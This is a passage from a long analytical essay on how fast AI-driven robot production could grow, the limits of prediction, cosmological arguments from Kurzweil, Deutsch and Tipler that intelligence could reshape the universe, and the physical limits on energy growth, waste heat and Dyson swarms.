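Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to increase physical production in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. They estimate that better workers, better-run firms and people moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build other machines. This could make production faster because small things take less time to make. They call their work a rough research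 note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

The estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses more detailed data from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder treats robots and computer chips as two more products and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them.

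| Source | Time for output or robots to double | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, simple example | About 2.5 years | Factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them do so |
| Binder | About 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays | Robots do all the work, using American methods from 2017 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, at first | Roughly 1 year, or "a few years" | AI controls physical technology like today's |
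| Davidson and Hadshar, eventually | Days or weeks | Robots keep getting easier to make |

The estimates of a year or two are plausible if the robots work as described. American manufacturers hold physical capital worth only about twice the value they add in a year, so they could in principle reproduce it in about two years. Binder also has a good answer to the objection that robots might be unable to do some jobs. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. His calculation assumes that AI can control robots well enough, which he argues for separately, citing recent progress and the skilled work people already do with remote-controlled machines.

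The estimate of days or weeks is much weaker. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it doubles after every three, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. After about six years and 18 doublings, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week. But if the first doublings take two years each and the growth rate doubles only after every five, the doubling time would take about 20 years to fall below two weeks.

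Extending the trend until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth gives doubling times of a few days in their cautious case and less than a second in their aggressive one. The second figure is absurd for machines whose parts have to come from mines and factories. They therefore base their upper limit on growth speed on animals, noting that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But flies and rats find their food ready-made and can reproduce without building chip factories. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

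The evidence from real robot production is mixed. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, a much older product whose output was doubling every eight years. If demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. From their projected starting point of 200,000 a year, this means doubling every six to eight months, even with people running everything. That is faster than Binder's whole economy, but a small industry can grow quickly more easily because it can take parts and workers from other industries.

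### A worked example: waiting for the gears

Denain and Rivière also identify the reducer as the part that would run short first. A humanoid robot needs one of these precision gears between the motor and each major joint. Even if all of today's reducer production went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

Suppose a company wants to design a new robot and start making it in large numbers. It takes 12 months to design and 6 months to test with prototypes. The company can then build its factory in 9 months, which Denain and Rivière consider realistic in China. At the same time, a supplier has to build a reducer plant, which takes 24 months. (Apart from the time for the factory, these figures are invented.)

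| | Design | Prototypes | Robot factory | Reducer plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| AI designs 1,000 times faster | 9 hours | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| AI also halves the prototype testing | 9 hours | 3 months | 9 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| AI also finds a design that uses widely available gears | 9 hours | 3 months | 9 months | not needed | 12 months |

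Because the robot factory and the reducer plant are built at the same time, only the slower one affects the total time. Speeding up the design a thousandfold makes the whole project only 1.4 times as fast, and finishing the robot factory sooner would not help while the company was waiting for reducers. The largest gain comes from an idea that removes the slowest step, the reducer plant. The nine months of factory construction then become the main constraint, and the project is 3.5 times as fast as it was with people. Kelly is right that thinking can't replace building, but a good enough thinker may find a way to reduce how much has to be built.

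### Slow adoption

Even a finished product changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool based on it, and law firms starting to use the tool. Narayanan adds, in slides on the same work, that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful. Where mistakes are dangerous, he and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind technical ability because institutions and regulators set limits.

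In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then. This shows that a hospital can use a lot of AI without replacing its experts, though AI may still have changed their work a lot. Official timetables can also cause delays. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, even though people were trying to hurry.

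Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. An AI that could do a whole job would fit into a company much as a new employee does, so the company would not need to reorganise as factories did for electricity. If one country banned automated factories, another could allow them and soon have far more industry.

This is a strong reply if AI can do whole jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be so different from earlier technologies. Their argument fits hospitals and courts well, since the law requires someone to take responsibility for decisions there. It is weaker for a new factory in a country that wants it built, although even that factory would need land and a grid connection.

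### Limits of prediction and DeepMind's caution

Some things would stay hard to predict for any intelligence because it could never measure the world precisely enough. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome completely. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Making measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days, because a thousandfold error takes about ten doublings to build up, and making them a million times more accurate would extend it by 40. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller, because errors grow faster at small scales. Genewein and colleagues mention organisms, economies and societies as other systems that may be too complex to simulate precisely enough, in which case even a superintelligence would have to wait and see what happened.

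Control does not always require prediction, though. A roof keeps out rain whether or not anyone forecast it, and a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. Engineers deliberately build things whose behaviour does not depend on tiny differences. Chaos therefore limits long-range plans for societies or the weather much more than it limits the construction of factories or power stations.

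Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that a superintelligence could do anything. Even an AI far beyond the human level, they write, would not necessarily be able to cure ageing, upload human brains, rearrange matter at will with tiny robots or build Dyson spheres, structures that would capture most of a star's light. It would still have to obey the laws of physics and work with incomplete information, and it would need time, energy and materials to build things. They also say that such general limits rarely show whether a particular feat is possible. To find out whether anyone could enclose a star, we have to study the materials, energy and orbits involved, however intelligent the builder might be.

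## Arguments that intelligence could reshape the universe

Some writers think they can show with a general argument that intelligence matters on a cosmic scale, whatever methods it uses. Kurzweil argues from the growth of computing power, the physicist David Deutsch from what knowledge makes possible, and the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler from the fate of the universe. Deutsch thinks intelligent beings could reshape the universe, Kurzweil expects them to, and Tipler maintains that the laws of physics require it.

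### Kurzweil's waking universe

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil divides history by what carries the most advanced patterns of information. First came atoms and molecules, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth epoch, which begins with the singularity, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, this combined intelligence spreads through the universe.

Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the website Edge, makes the case for that last step. It runs roughly as follows:

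1. Intelligence already overrules the unintelligent forces of nature on a small scale.
2. Its power grows exponentially.
3. So, some time in the 22nd century, it will be using nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system.
4. It will then want to expand further, and will spread as fast as physics allows until it fills the universe.

His example for the first premise is an asteroid heading for Earth. Large asteroids have changed the course of evolution, but he expects us to see the next one coming and deal with it. NASA has since provided a little support for this. In 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into an asteroid about 150 metres wide and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. But the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide, with roughly 300,000 times the volume.

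The word "overrule" is misleading here, as Kurzweil partly concedes when he says that intelligence manipulates natural laws without repealing them. A small push can deflect an asteroid because its effect builds up over years. Changing the asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second ten years before impact moves it by about 6,300 kilometres, roughly the radius of the Earth. Nobody knows of a comparable push that would change how the universe expands.

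To support the second premise, Kurzweil estimates that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, which would multiply it by at least 10<sup>90</sup> in 300 years. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that all the matter in the universe could hold about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, so Kurzweil concludes that "within 300 years, we would saturate the whole universe with our intelligence". He adds that this holds only if the speed of light is not a limit, which he calls a conjecture.

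The calculation gives the date at which the curve reaches a certain amount of computing, but it doesn't show that anyone could build that much. Computing has grown because people made components smaller and cheaper and used more of them. Once machines were using all the nearby matter as efficiently as physics allows, further growth would require new matter, which they could reach only as fast as they could travel. At a constant speed, the volume of space within reach grows with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and the two-hundredth year of expansion, it would grow eightfold, whereas Kurzweil's curve would rise by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>.

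Kurzweil and Tipler both expected intelligence to fill the universe, but they disagreed about whether the speed of light would limit how fast it could spread. Terasem, an organisation interested in digital immortality, published their exchange in its journal. Kurzweil said that filling the universe might take a few centuries if the speed of light is no barrier and billions of years if it is. He suggested that engineers might use wormholes, which are hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space, or amplify tiny changes in the speed of light that some disputed measurements seemed to show. Tipler answered that such ideas contradict the laws of physics as we now understand them, and that even superintelligent machines can't change those laws.

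In the magazine interview *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that "the whole universe will, essentially, wake up". He complained that cosmologists discuss whether the universe will collapse or expand for ever without considering that an intelligent civilisation might decide the matter. The complaint about this omission is fair, but he does not explain how a civilisation could do so. His argument covers only the conversion of matter into computers, and a universe full of computers might still be unable to stop its own expansion.

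### Deutsch's argument from knowledge

Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, doesn't need exponential growth. His best-known example, from *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), is the Sun. According to the standard theory of stars, it will shine steadily for about another five billion years, then swell to about a hundred times its present diameter and engulf the Earth. If any of our descendants still live here, they may not want that to happen. His argument can be put in four steps:

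1. Any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge.
2. No physics we know forbids removing matter from the Sun, which in broad terms is how people could keep it from swelling.
3. Whether anyone does this depends on what our descendants know and what they choose.
4. So nobody can predict the Sun's far future without taking a position on the future of knowledge.

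Deutsch defends the first step in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris. He argues that if something stayed impossible no matter how much people knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and a law of nature would explain it. He concludes that anything the laws of nature permit is achievable with enough knowledge.

Harris suspected that Deutsch's argument relied on a verbal trick. He imagined two surgeons stranded on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese, with a friend who needs his appendix removed. The surgeons know everything about the operation, and no law of nature forbids it, but they have no instruments and nothing to make them from. Deutsch replied that the laws of physics do forbid the operation for people in that place with those materials, just as they forbid anyone from reaching the nearest star within a year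 of leaving Earth.

This answer saves the principle but makes it less informative. If shortages of time and material count as laws of nature, we can't tell whether those laws forbid a project until we work out how much time and material it needs. Deutsch is right that physics doesn't obviously forbid removing matter from the Sun. But to show that our descendants could do it, someone would have to describe a method and show that they could carry it out in time.

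Deutsch gives a general reason to think that materials are rarely the obstacle. His example is a cube of intergalactic space as wide as the solar system, containing almost nothing but stray hydrogen. If someone sent a machine there that could build anything it had instructions for, it could collect the hydrogen, turn it into heavier elements and use them to build a space station for people, who would then expand it. At the universe's average density, about one atom in every four cubic metres, a cube as wide as Neptune's orbit would hold some 300 million tonnes of ordinary matter, which is also Deutsch's figure for the mass of the Great Wall of China. So even nearly empty space may contain enough material to start with, though nobody knows how to build the machine, which is the difficult part.

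Deutsch uses the Great Wall as one of his examples against judging importance by size. When people built it, all of humanity together weighed about ten million tonnes, a thirtieth of his figure for the wall. Plants made a thousand trillion tonnes of oxygen, and so transformed the atmosphere, as a side effect of copying their genes. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013), Deutsch goes further and says that almost all possible physical changes can happen only where there is a lot of knowledge. The examples of the wall and the plants show that a small thing can have large effects if it contains the right information, but they concern the surface of one planet, so they can't show how large the effects can get.

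The conclusion about the Sun is valid but weaker than it first appears. If our descendants have even a tiny chance of controlling the Sun, its future depends on them to some extent. But if that chance is one in a billion, an astronomer who ignores people will almost certainly make the right prediction. Deutsch thinks the chance is much higher. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that nothing except the laws of physics can permanently prevent people from creating knowledge. But that is a claim about what people can do, and he told Harris that "nothing is guaranteed", including the survival of our species. Our descendants might also leave the solar system or cool the Earth instead of changing the Sun, or they might mine the Sun for raw materials long before it swelled.

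### Cosmic reach without a superhuman mind

Contrary to the usual picture of superintelligence, Deutsch argues that no alien or machine could have an explanation that humans couldn't understand in principle. His reasoning is that all thinking is computation, and that every general-purpose computer, including the human brain, can run the same programs if it has enough memory and time. If we ran short of memory or speed, we could add more, as we already do with writing and computers. He even guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge needed to learn language, if surgeons could implant it.

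Harris asked about a world of seven billion people, none of whom could follow Turing's work. Deutsch replied that this describes most of human history, when people had the same capacity as we do but their culture prevented them from using it.

This is a good reason to doubt that a machine's thoughts would be forever beyond our understanding, but we might still be unable to keep up. If a machine took an hour to produce an argument that a person would need a million years to check, the person could understand it in principle but never in practice. Vinge's wall across the future might therefore be real for anyone living alongside such a machine, even if Deutsch is right about computation.

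Deutsch thinks the future has always been unpredictable, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. On this view, AI wouldn't create a new barrier to prediction. He accepts that intelligence could change the universe on a cosmic scale, but rejects the idea of a fundamentally different kind of mind from ours. He counts AI systems that can create explanations as people, and expects them to share in whatever people achieve.

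### Barrow and Tipler's Omega Point

Barrow and Tipler's book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) begins with the trivial point that we could only find ourselves in a universe that allows us to exist. It ends with their Final Anthropic Principle, which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and that "once it comes into existence, it will never die out". *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* (Ćirković and Bostrom, 1999) quotes the principle in full.

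The book's closing lines predict that life will gain control of all matter and forces, in our universe and every other possible one. Martin Gardner, a writer on mathematics and science, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books and thought this last principle belonged to "metaphysics and fantasy". He also called it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP, according to Centauri Dreams' *On John Barrow (1952-2020)* (2020).

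Tipler developed the idea in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He named the final state of the universe the Omega Point, a term he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The core of the theory is this:

1. The universe is finite, and will eventually stop expanding and collapse.
2. If it collapses in the right way, computers can carry out infinitely many steps before the end.
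3. Such a collapse is unstable, so intelligent life has to steer it, and has to do so throughout space.
4. Life, or computation, must continue without limit.
5. So life will spread through the whole universe and take control of it.

If each billion steps took half as long as the billion before, a computer could complete infinitely many steps within the universe's last second. A mind running on that computer would have infinitely many thoughts, so it would experience its life as endless. The mathematics is the same as in Solomonoff's example of computers that keep doubling in speed.

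The computer would also need unlimited energy. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, explains how a collapsing universe could supply it. Physicists count gravitational energy as negative, and in a closed universe it exactly cancels all the positive energy. As the universe shrinks, the gravitational energy falls without limit, so the available positive energy rises without limit. Life would tap this energy by using a collapse that is faster in some directions than in others.

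The directions would have to keep changing, more and more violently, and any small error would grow. Life would have to correct the errors by manipulating gravity across all of space, so it would need to have colonised everything beforehand. The philosopher Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, finds it hard to imagine any form of life in conditions that tear protons and neutrons apart. Deutsch, who defended the scientific core of the theory in 1997, accepted that the computers would have to be made of exotic states of particles and gravity. Without a quantum theory of gravity, nobody can say whether such states exist.

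The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Tipler has defended in several ways. In his 1994 book, he later told Horgan, he only worked out the consequences of assuming that life survives to the end of time. In that version, life must take over the universe if it is to last for ever, but it may die out instead. Tipler also wrote in the book that he didn't yet believe in the Omega Point, because its only support so far was its theoretical beauty.

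Deutsch based his version of the Omega Point theory on his Turing principle, that it is physically possible to build a computer that can simulate any physical environment. Since such a computer may need unlimited memory and time, he inferred that the universe must be able to supply them. He thought the Omega Point should be the prevailing theory of the far future until an experiment or some other finding refuted it. Tipler later posted Deutsch's chapter with his own replies on a web page titled *Famous Physicist Defends the Physics of OPT*.

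### The discovery of 1998

In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of space itself that pushes space apart. This energy makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's total, and matter makes up most of the rest.

This removed the support for the first step of Tipler's argument. The universe can collapse only if gravity overcomes the expansion. When distances in the universe double, the same matter is spread over eight times the volume, but each cubic metre of empty space keeps the same energy. Matter's share of the total falls from about 30 per cent to 5 per cent, and after another doubling to less than 1 per cent, so a collapse becomes less and less likely. *The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013) also counts the discovery against the Omega Point,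 and Ćirković and Bostrom conclude that it refutes the Final Anthropic Principle for a single universe.

Some theories describe our universe as one region among many, and life might survive by escaping to a younger region, perhaps through a wormhole. But that wouldn't explain why travellers from much older regions haven't already come here. The simplest explanation is that such journeys are impossible, in which case life in our region can't escape either.

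Recent measurements have made the future of the expansion less certain. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI survey, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that the energy driving the expansion is weakening. If it weakened enough and eventually reversed, the universe might collapse after all. The hints fell short of the usual standard for a discovery, and a collapse might not be the kind that Tipler's argument requires. In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), Tipler accepts a mathematical result that universes ending in a single point make up a vanishingly small share of possible closed universes. He takes this to mean that life must steer the universe to such an end, but it could equally mean that no such end is coming.

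Tipler didn't give up the theory. Horgan (2024) reports in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* that Tipler admitted he had expected the acceleration to happen while the universe was contracting, and called this "the worst mistake of my life". But he now argues that life will one day control the acceleration and reverse its effects.

Tipler also claims to have a proof that no longer assumes life's survival. Black holes slowly evaporate, and he argues that if one evaporated completely it would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must end first. He then combines a limit on stored information with the rule that disorder never decreases, and infers that the universe must end in a single point, with life present to guide it there.

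The first step of this proof is doubtful. Stephen Hawking, who discovered that black holes evaporate, once believed that they destroy information, but he changed his mind in 2004. Most physicists who work on the problem now expect the information to come out in the radiation, though they disagree about how. If they are right, black holes can evaporate completely without breaking any law of physics, and the universe does not have to end first.

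### Is a possibility a destiny?

The most common mistake in this literature is to treat what could happen as what will happen. Kurzweil says of possible ways around the speed of light that "if there are ways, they'll be found", because he reasons that intelligence can master any mechanism it discovers. Deutsch mostly avoids this mistake.

Defenders can answer that cosmic time is so long that whatever is possible and useful should happen eventually, but this assumes that civilisations can keep trying for ever. Suppose, for illustration, that in each century a civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of starting to expand into space and a 1 per cent chance of dying out or permanently losing the ability. The chance that it ever expands is then only about half, however long the universe lasts, because a permanent failure ends the attempts.

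A theory that depends on many assumptions is also much less likely to be true than any one of them. Oppy identifies six assumptions in the Omega Point theory, on matters ranging from the shape of the universe to the behaviour of future computers, and sees no good reason to accept any of them. Even if each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about one in four.

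### Is the universe for something?

Another objection is that these writers read a purpose into cosmology. Kurzweil begins his talk by describing a universe "set up in an exquisitely specific way" that allowed people to evolve. Tipler writes that the survival of intelligent life is "one of the goals of the universe". Edwards, in *The Final Anthropic Principle*, interprets Barrow and Tipler as claiming that the universe exists to bring about God. The philosopher Mary Midgley criticised Tipler and others in *Science as Salvation* (1992) for presenting religious hopes as science.

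Tipler argues that explanations in terms of final goals are as legitimate as explanations in terms of causes, because the equations of quantum mechanics work equally well in both directions in time. A complete description of the universe's final state therefore determines its past, just as a complete description of its past determines its final state. But being able to calculate backwards from a state doesn't make that state a goal. We could work out how a game of billiards on a frictionless table began from the final positions and speeds of the balls, but the balls weren't trying to end up there. The equations would work just as well for a universe that ended with no life in it.

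James Gardner, a lawyer and science writer (not the reviewer of the same surname), proposed a different kind of purpose in *Biocosm* (2003). He suggested that universes reproduce through highly evolved intelligence, which creates new universes with physical laws that favour life. This would explain why our own universe's laws suit life so well. The idea gives intelligence a function, but nobody knows how to make a universe or choose its laws. It also explains our universe's suitability for life by appealing to an earlier universe that was also suitable, so it doesn't explain how the series began.

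Deutsch says that intelligent beings will choose what happens, and his view does not depend on a purpose of this kind. If our descendants turn the Sun into building material, he says, they will do it because they want to.

### How far can we extend a success?

All three arguments extrapolate from something familiar, such as a deflected asteroid, a wall or a working computer, to stars or the whole universe. Critics object that nobody has shown that the successes would continue at larger scales.

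Deutsch argues that whether something counts as an extrapolation depends on which theory we start from. If our best explanation of computing sets no upper limit, then the sceptic is adding an unexplained one merely because the larger case is unfamiliar. This is often a good way to reason. Astronomers apply the law of gravity to galaxies that nobody has visited, and it would be strange to assume that the law stopped working at some arbitrary distance.

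But he gave this answer in defence of the Omega Point, and one year later the observations went against it. His theory of computing may have been sound, but he was wrong to infer from it what the universe as a whole must be like. We can use a well-tested explanation to predict what will happen if nothing else interferes, but we can only find out whether something does by observation.

### Ability, desire and the few who expand

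Even if our descendants could rearrange stars, they might not want to. Deutsch imagines a medieval master builder who foresees our technology exactly. The builder predicts that by the year 2000 there will be cathedrals a mile high, since we could build one with a smaller share of our wealth than an ordinary cathedral cost in his day. He is wrong because we no longer care about cathedrals as he did.

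Tipler replied that a mile-high building would be at or beyond the limits of present technology, and that someone will build the cathedral eventually. He may be right about the technology, as the world's tallest completed building is only about half a mile high. But supersonic passenger flight is a clearer example of Deutsch's point. Airlines offered it for 27 years and stopped in 2003 because too few people wanted it at the price, even though the technology worked.

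The best reply is that reshaping the galaxy doesn't require everyone to want it. Tipler points out that one space probe would be enough if it could build copies of itself from the material in each star system it reached and send them on. Its makers would pay for only one probe, and almost any motive would do, such as exploring, contacting other beings, or surviving the death of their own star. Kurzweil argues similarly that one alien civilisation might decide to stay hidden, but surely not every one of millions.

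The argument is about probability. The table gives the chance that at least one group launches such a probe, assuming that several groups are able to, that each has the same small chance of doing so, and that their decisions are independent.

| Number of groups | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

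A small minority could be enough to colonise the galaxy, and its descendants would then live in most inhabited places. Most people's lack of interest in colonisation is therefore not enough reason to predict a quiet future.

The argument is weaker if the decisions aren't independent. A government that controlled every launch site could stop a thousand groups as easily as one. Tipler answers that no government could control a whole galaxy, because its orders could travel no faster than light. This is a good reason to think expansion would be hard to stop once it began, but a ban could work while everyone still lived around one star. The groups that left first might also prevent others from following.

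Tipler's point about government also creates a problem for his theory. He compares expanding life to locusts that devour everything they reach, and argues that nobody could restrain it. But to reach the Omega Point, life would have to avoid using up its resources too soon and later act together across the whole universe. He thinks that if intelligent species are rare, the speed of light will slow their consumption to the right rate. That might solve the resource problem, but it doesn't explain why descendants who had been apart for billions of years would co-operate.

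Probes could also fill the galaxy without rearranging it. A probe built only to look for life could visit a star system, make a few copies of itself from an asteroid and leave everything else as it was. This would satisfy most of the motives Tipler mentions. Stars would be dismantled only if at least one group wanted far more energy or material than exploration needs, and kept wanting it through many generations of copies. Competition might favour such groups, because those that gathered more could build more copies, but copying errors or a change of values could also lead them to behave differently.

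## What known physics permits

The main physical limits on how far and how fast our descendants could go come from the speed of light, heat and the expansion of the universe. None of these obviously prevents a civilisation from using most of the light of its own star. Beyond one star, though, the kind of growth we are used to soon becomes impossible.

### Where exponential growth breaks down

The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy extended growth of 2.3 per cent a year into the future, a rate he chose because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, or 20 trillion times what we use, so the time until we would need all of it is

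ln(2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ÷ ln(1.023) ≈ 1,350 years.

The starting figure makes little difference. If we already used 50% more energy, we would reach the Sun's output only 18 years sooner. Reaching the galaxy's output, about 100 billion times the Sun's, would take only another 1,100 years at the same growth rate.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by their power. In the usual version of his scale, a Type I civilisation uses the power available to a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. The astronomer Brian Lacki (2025) points out in *Ground to Dust* that Kardashev measured the power a civilisation puts into its broadcasts. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) adds a fourth level for everything we could ever reach. The power figures below are from that paper.

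| Level | Power in watts | Time to get there at 2.3% a year | Time for light from Earth to reach all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 400 years | A fraction of a second |
| Star | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,350 years | Minutes |
| Galaxy | 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> | 2,450 years | About 75,000 years |
| Reachable universe | 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 3,400 years | Half the galaxies within 30 billion years |

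On the growth curve, we would be using the whole galaxy more than 70,000 years before anything from Earth could reach its far side. Murphy knew this, and he called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and said that their flaws were the point of the exercise.

The speed of light limits how long a civilisation's power use can grow exponentially. Suppose it uses every star within *R* light-years. Its power grows with the volume of that sphere, or *R*³, so the percentage growth in power is three times the percentage growth in *R*. Since *R* can't grow by more than one light-year a year, power can't grow faster than 3/*R* a year. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, derive the same limit. Growth of 2.3 per cent a year becomes impossible once *R* exceeds 130 light-years. A sphere of that radius contains roughly 40,000 stars. Even if they were all as bright as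 the Sun, they would support less than 500 years of growth beyond the Sun's total output.

From then on, power can rise at most as the cube of time. At a radius of 1,000 light-years, this limits growth to 0.3 per cent a year, and the limit keeps falling as the sphere expands. It soon falls faster, because most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc only about a thousand light-years thick, so the sphere runs out of new stars above and below.

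Nachtrieb of MIT and Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin think AI could make us reach these limits much sooner. AI used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, but its demand had grown by about 15 per cent a year for five years. If that continued, AI would use as much electricity as everything else combined by around 2050. If all energy use grew that fast, we would need the Sun's entire output in a little over 200 years, and the speed of light would stop that growth once we had spread 20 light-years. But we can infer very little about the next two centuries from five years of data on data centres.

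The oceans contain deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors might burn. By one estimate, if we could burn all of it, it would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but less than 900 years if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year.

### Too much heat for one planet

Nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Human energy use is now about 0.02 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the surface by roughly a hundredth of a degree. After 180 years of growth at 2.3 per cent a year, it would be about 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, and the warming would be about 0.7°C even without greenhouse gas emissions. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy calculates that growth of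 about 2 per cent a year would boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years.

No fuel avoids this, since fusion power also heats the planet, as coal does. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they can't supply more power than the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by even 1 per cent a year, the waste heat would make a planet like ours uninhabitable within about a thousand years. A civilisation could avoid this by holding its energy use steady, moving it into space, or blocking some of its star's light, though blocking light would leave less for solar power. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) adds that heat may keep a civilisation from ever reaching Type I on its home planet and may push it to spread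 out. A civilisation that wanted to keep growing would therefore have a physical reason to build in space, even if it had no wish to explore.

### Dyson's swarm

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. He imagined taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter to build them, a task that would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Most later designs are Dyson swarms, in which many separate collectors orbit the star. They avoid the problems of the solid shell that people often picture, which would be under more stress than any known material could bear and would have nothing to keep it centred on the star.

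A swarm makes far more energy available, but it still has to lose heat. If it captured all the Sun's light, it would have to radiate the same amount of energy from its outer side. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, its temperature would be about 360°C. At the Earth's distance it would be about 120°C, and to stay at a comfortable 27°C the swarm would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

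### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed plan for building a swarm. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers could plausibly build within known physics. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be done can be automated.

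Their plan uses Mercury because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. It has four steps:

1. Machines install one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the energy throws material into space. The rest goes on processing or is lost.
3. Half of the material becomes thin mirrors and other collectors, which are in orbit around the Sun about five years later.
4. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, where it lifts more material.

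Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the first square kilometre of mirrors could lift about 33 kilograms of material off Mercury each second. In five years, that would be enough to build about 670 square kilometres of mirrors, which could then lift 670 times as much. They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. Half its mass, spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

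The schedule is extremely optimistic, but the outcome doesn't depend much on it. Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. That would take about 55 years if the area doubled every year, as Binder estimates a robot economy could, and about 550 years if it doubled every ten. Growth can be exponential here because all the material is close by.

Armstrong and Sandberg mention that Mercury's core would need cooling, but they don't calculate how long this would take. Lifting all of Mercury into space takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, and their plan allows another nine times that amount for processing and losses. If only a tenth of that extra energy became heat on the planet, and the builders let the surface reach about 700°C, Mercury would need about 12,000 years to radiate the heat away. The builders could shorten this time by launching the material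 hot and processing it in orbit, where they could build huge radiators. Heat is therefore a serious problem for the 31-year schedule, though it wouldn't stop a civilisation that could wait.

Collisions between collectors are a more lasting problem. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that small course corrections would deal with them, but Lacki has since calculated what happens if the corrections stop. In a swarm with random orbits, each collector can expect to be hit after roughly

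orbital period ÷ (2π × share of the star covered).

For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, this is about two months. The fragments then hit other collectors and make more fragments, so the whole swarm could be dust within days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a complete swarm left to itself on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

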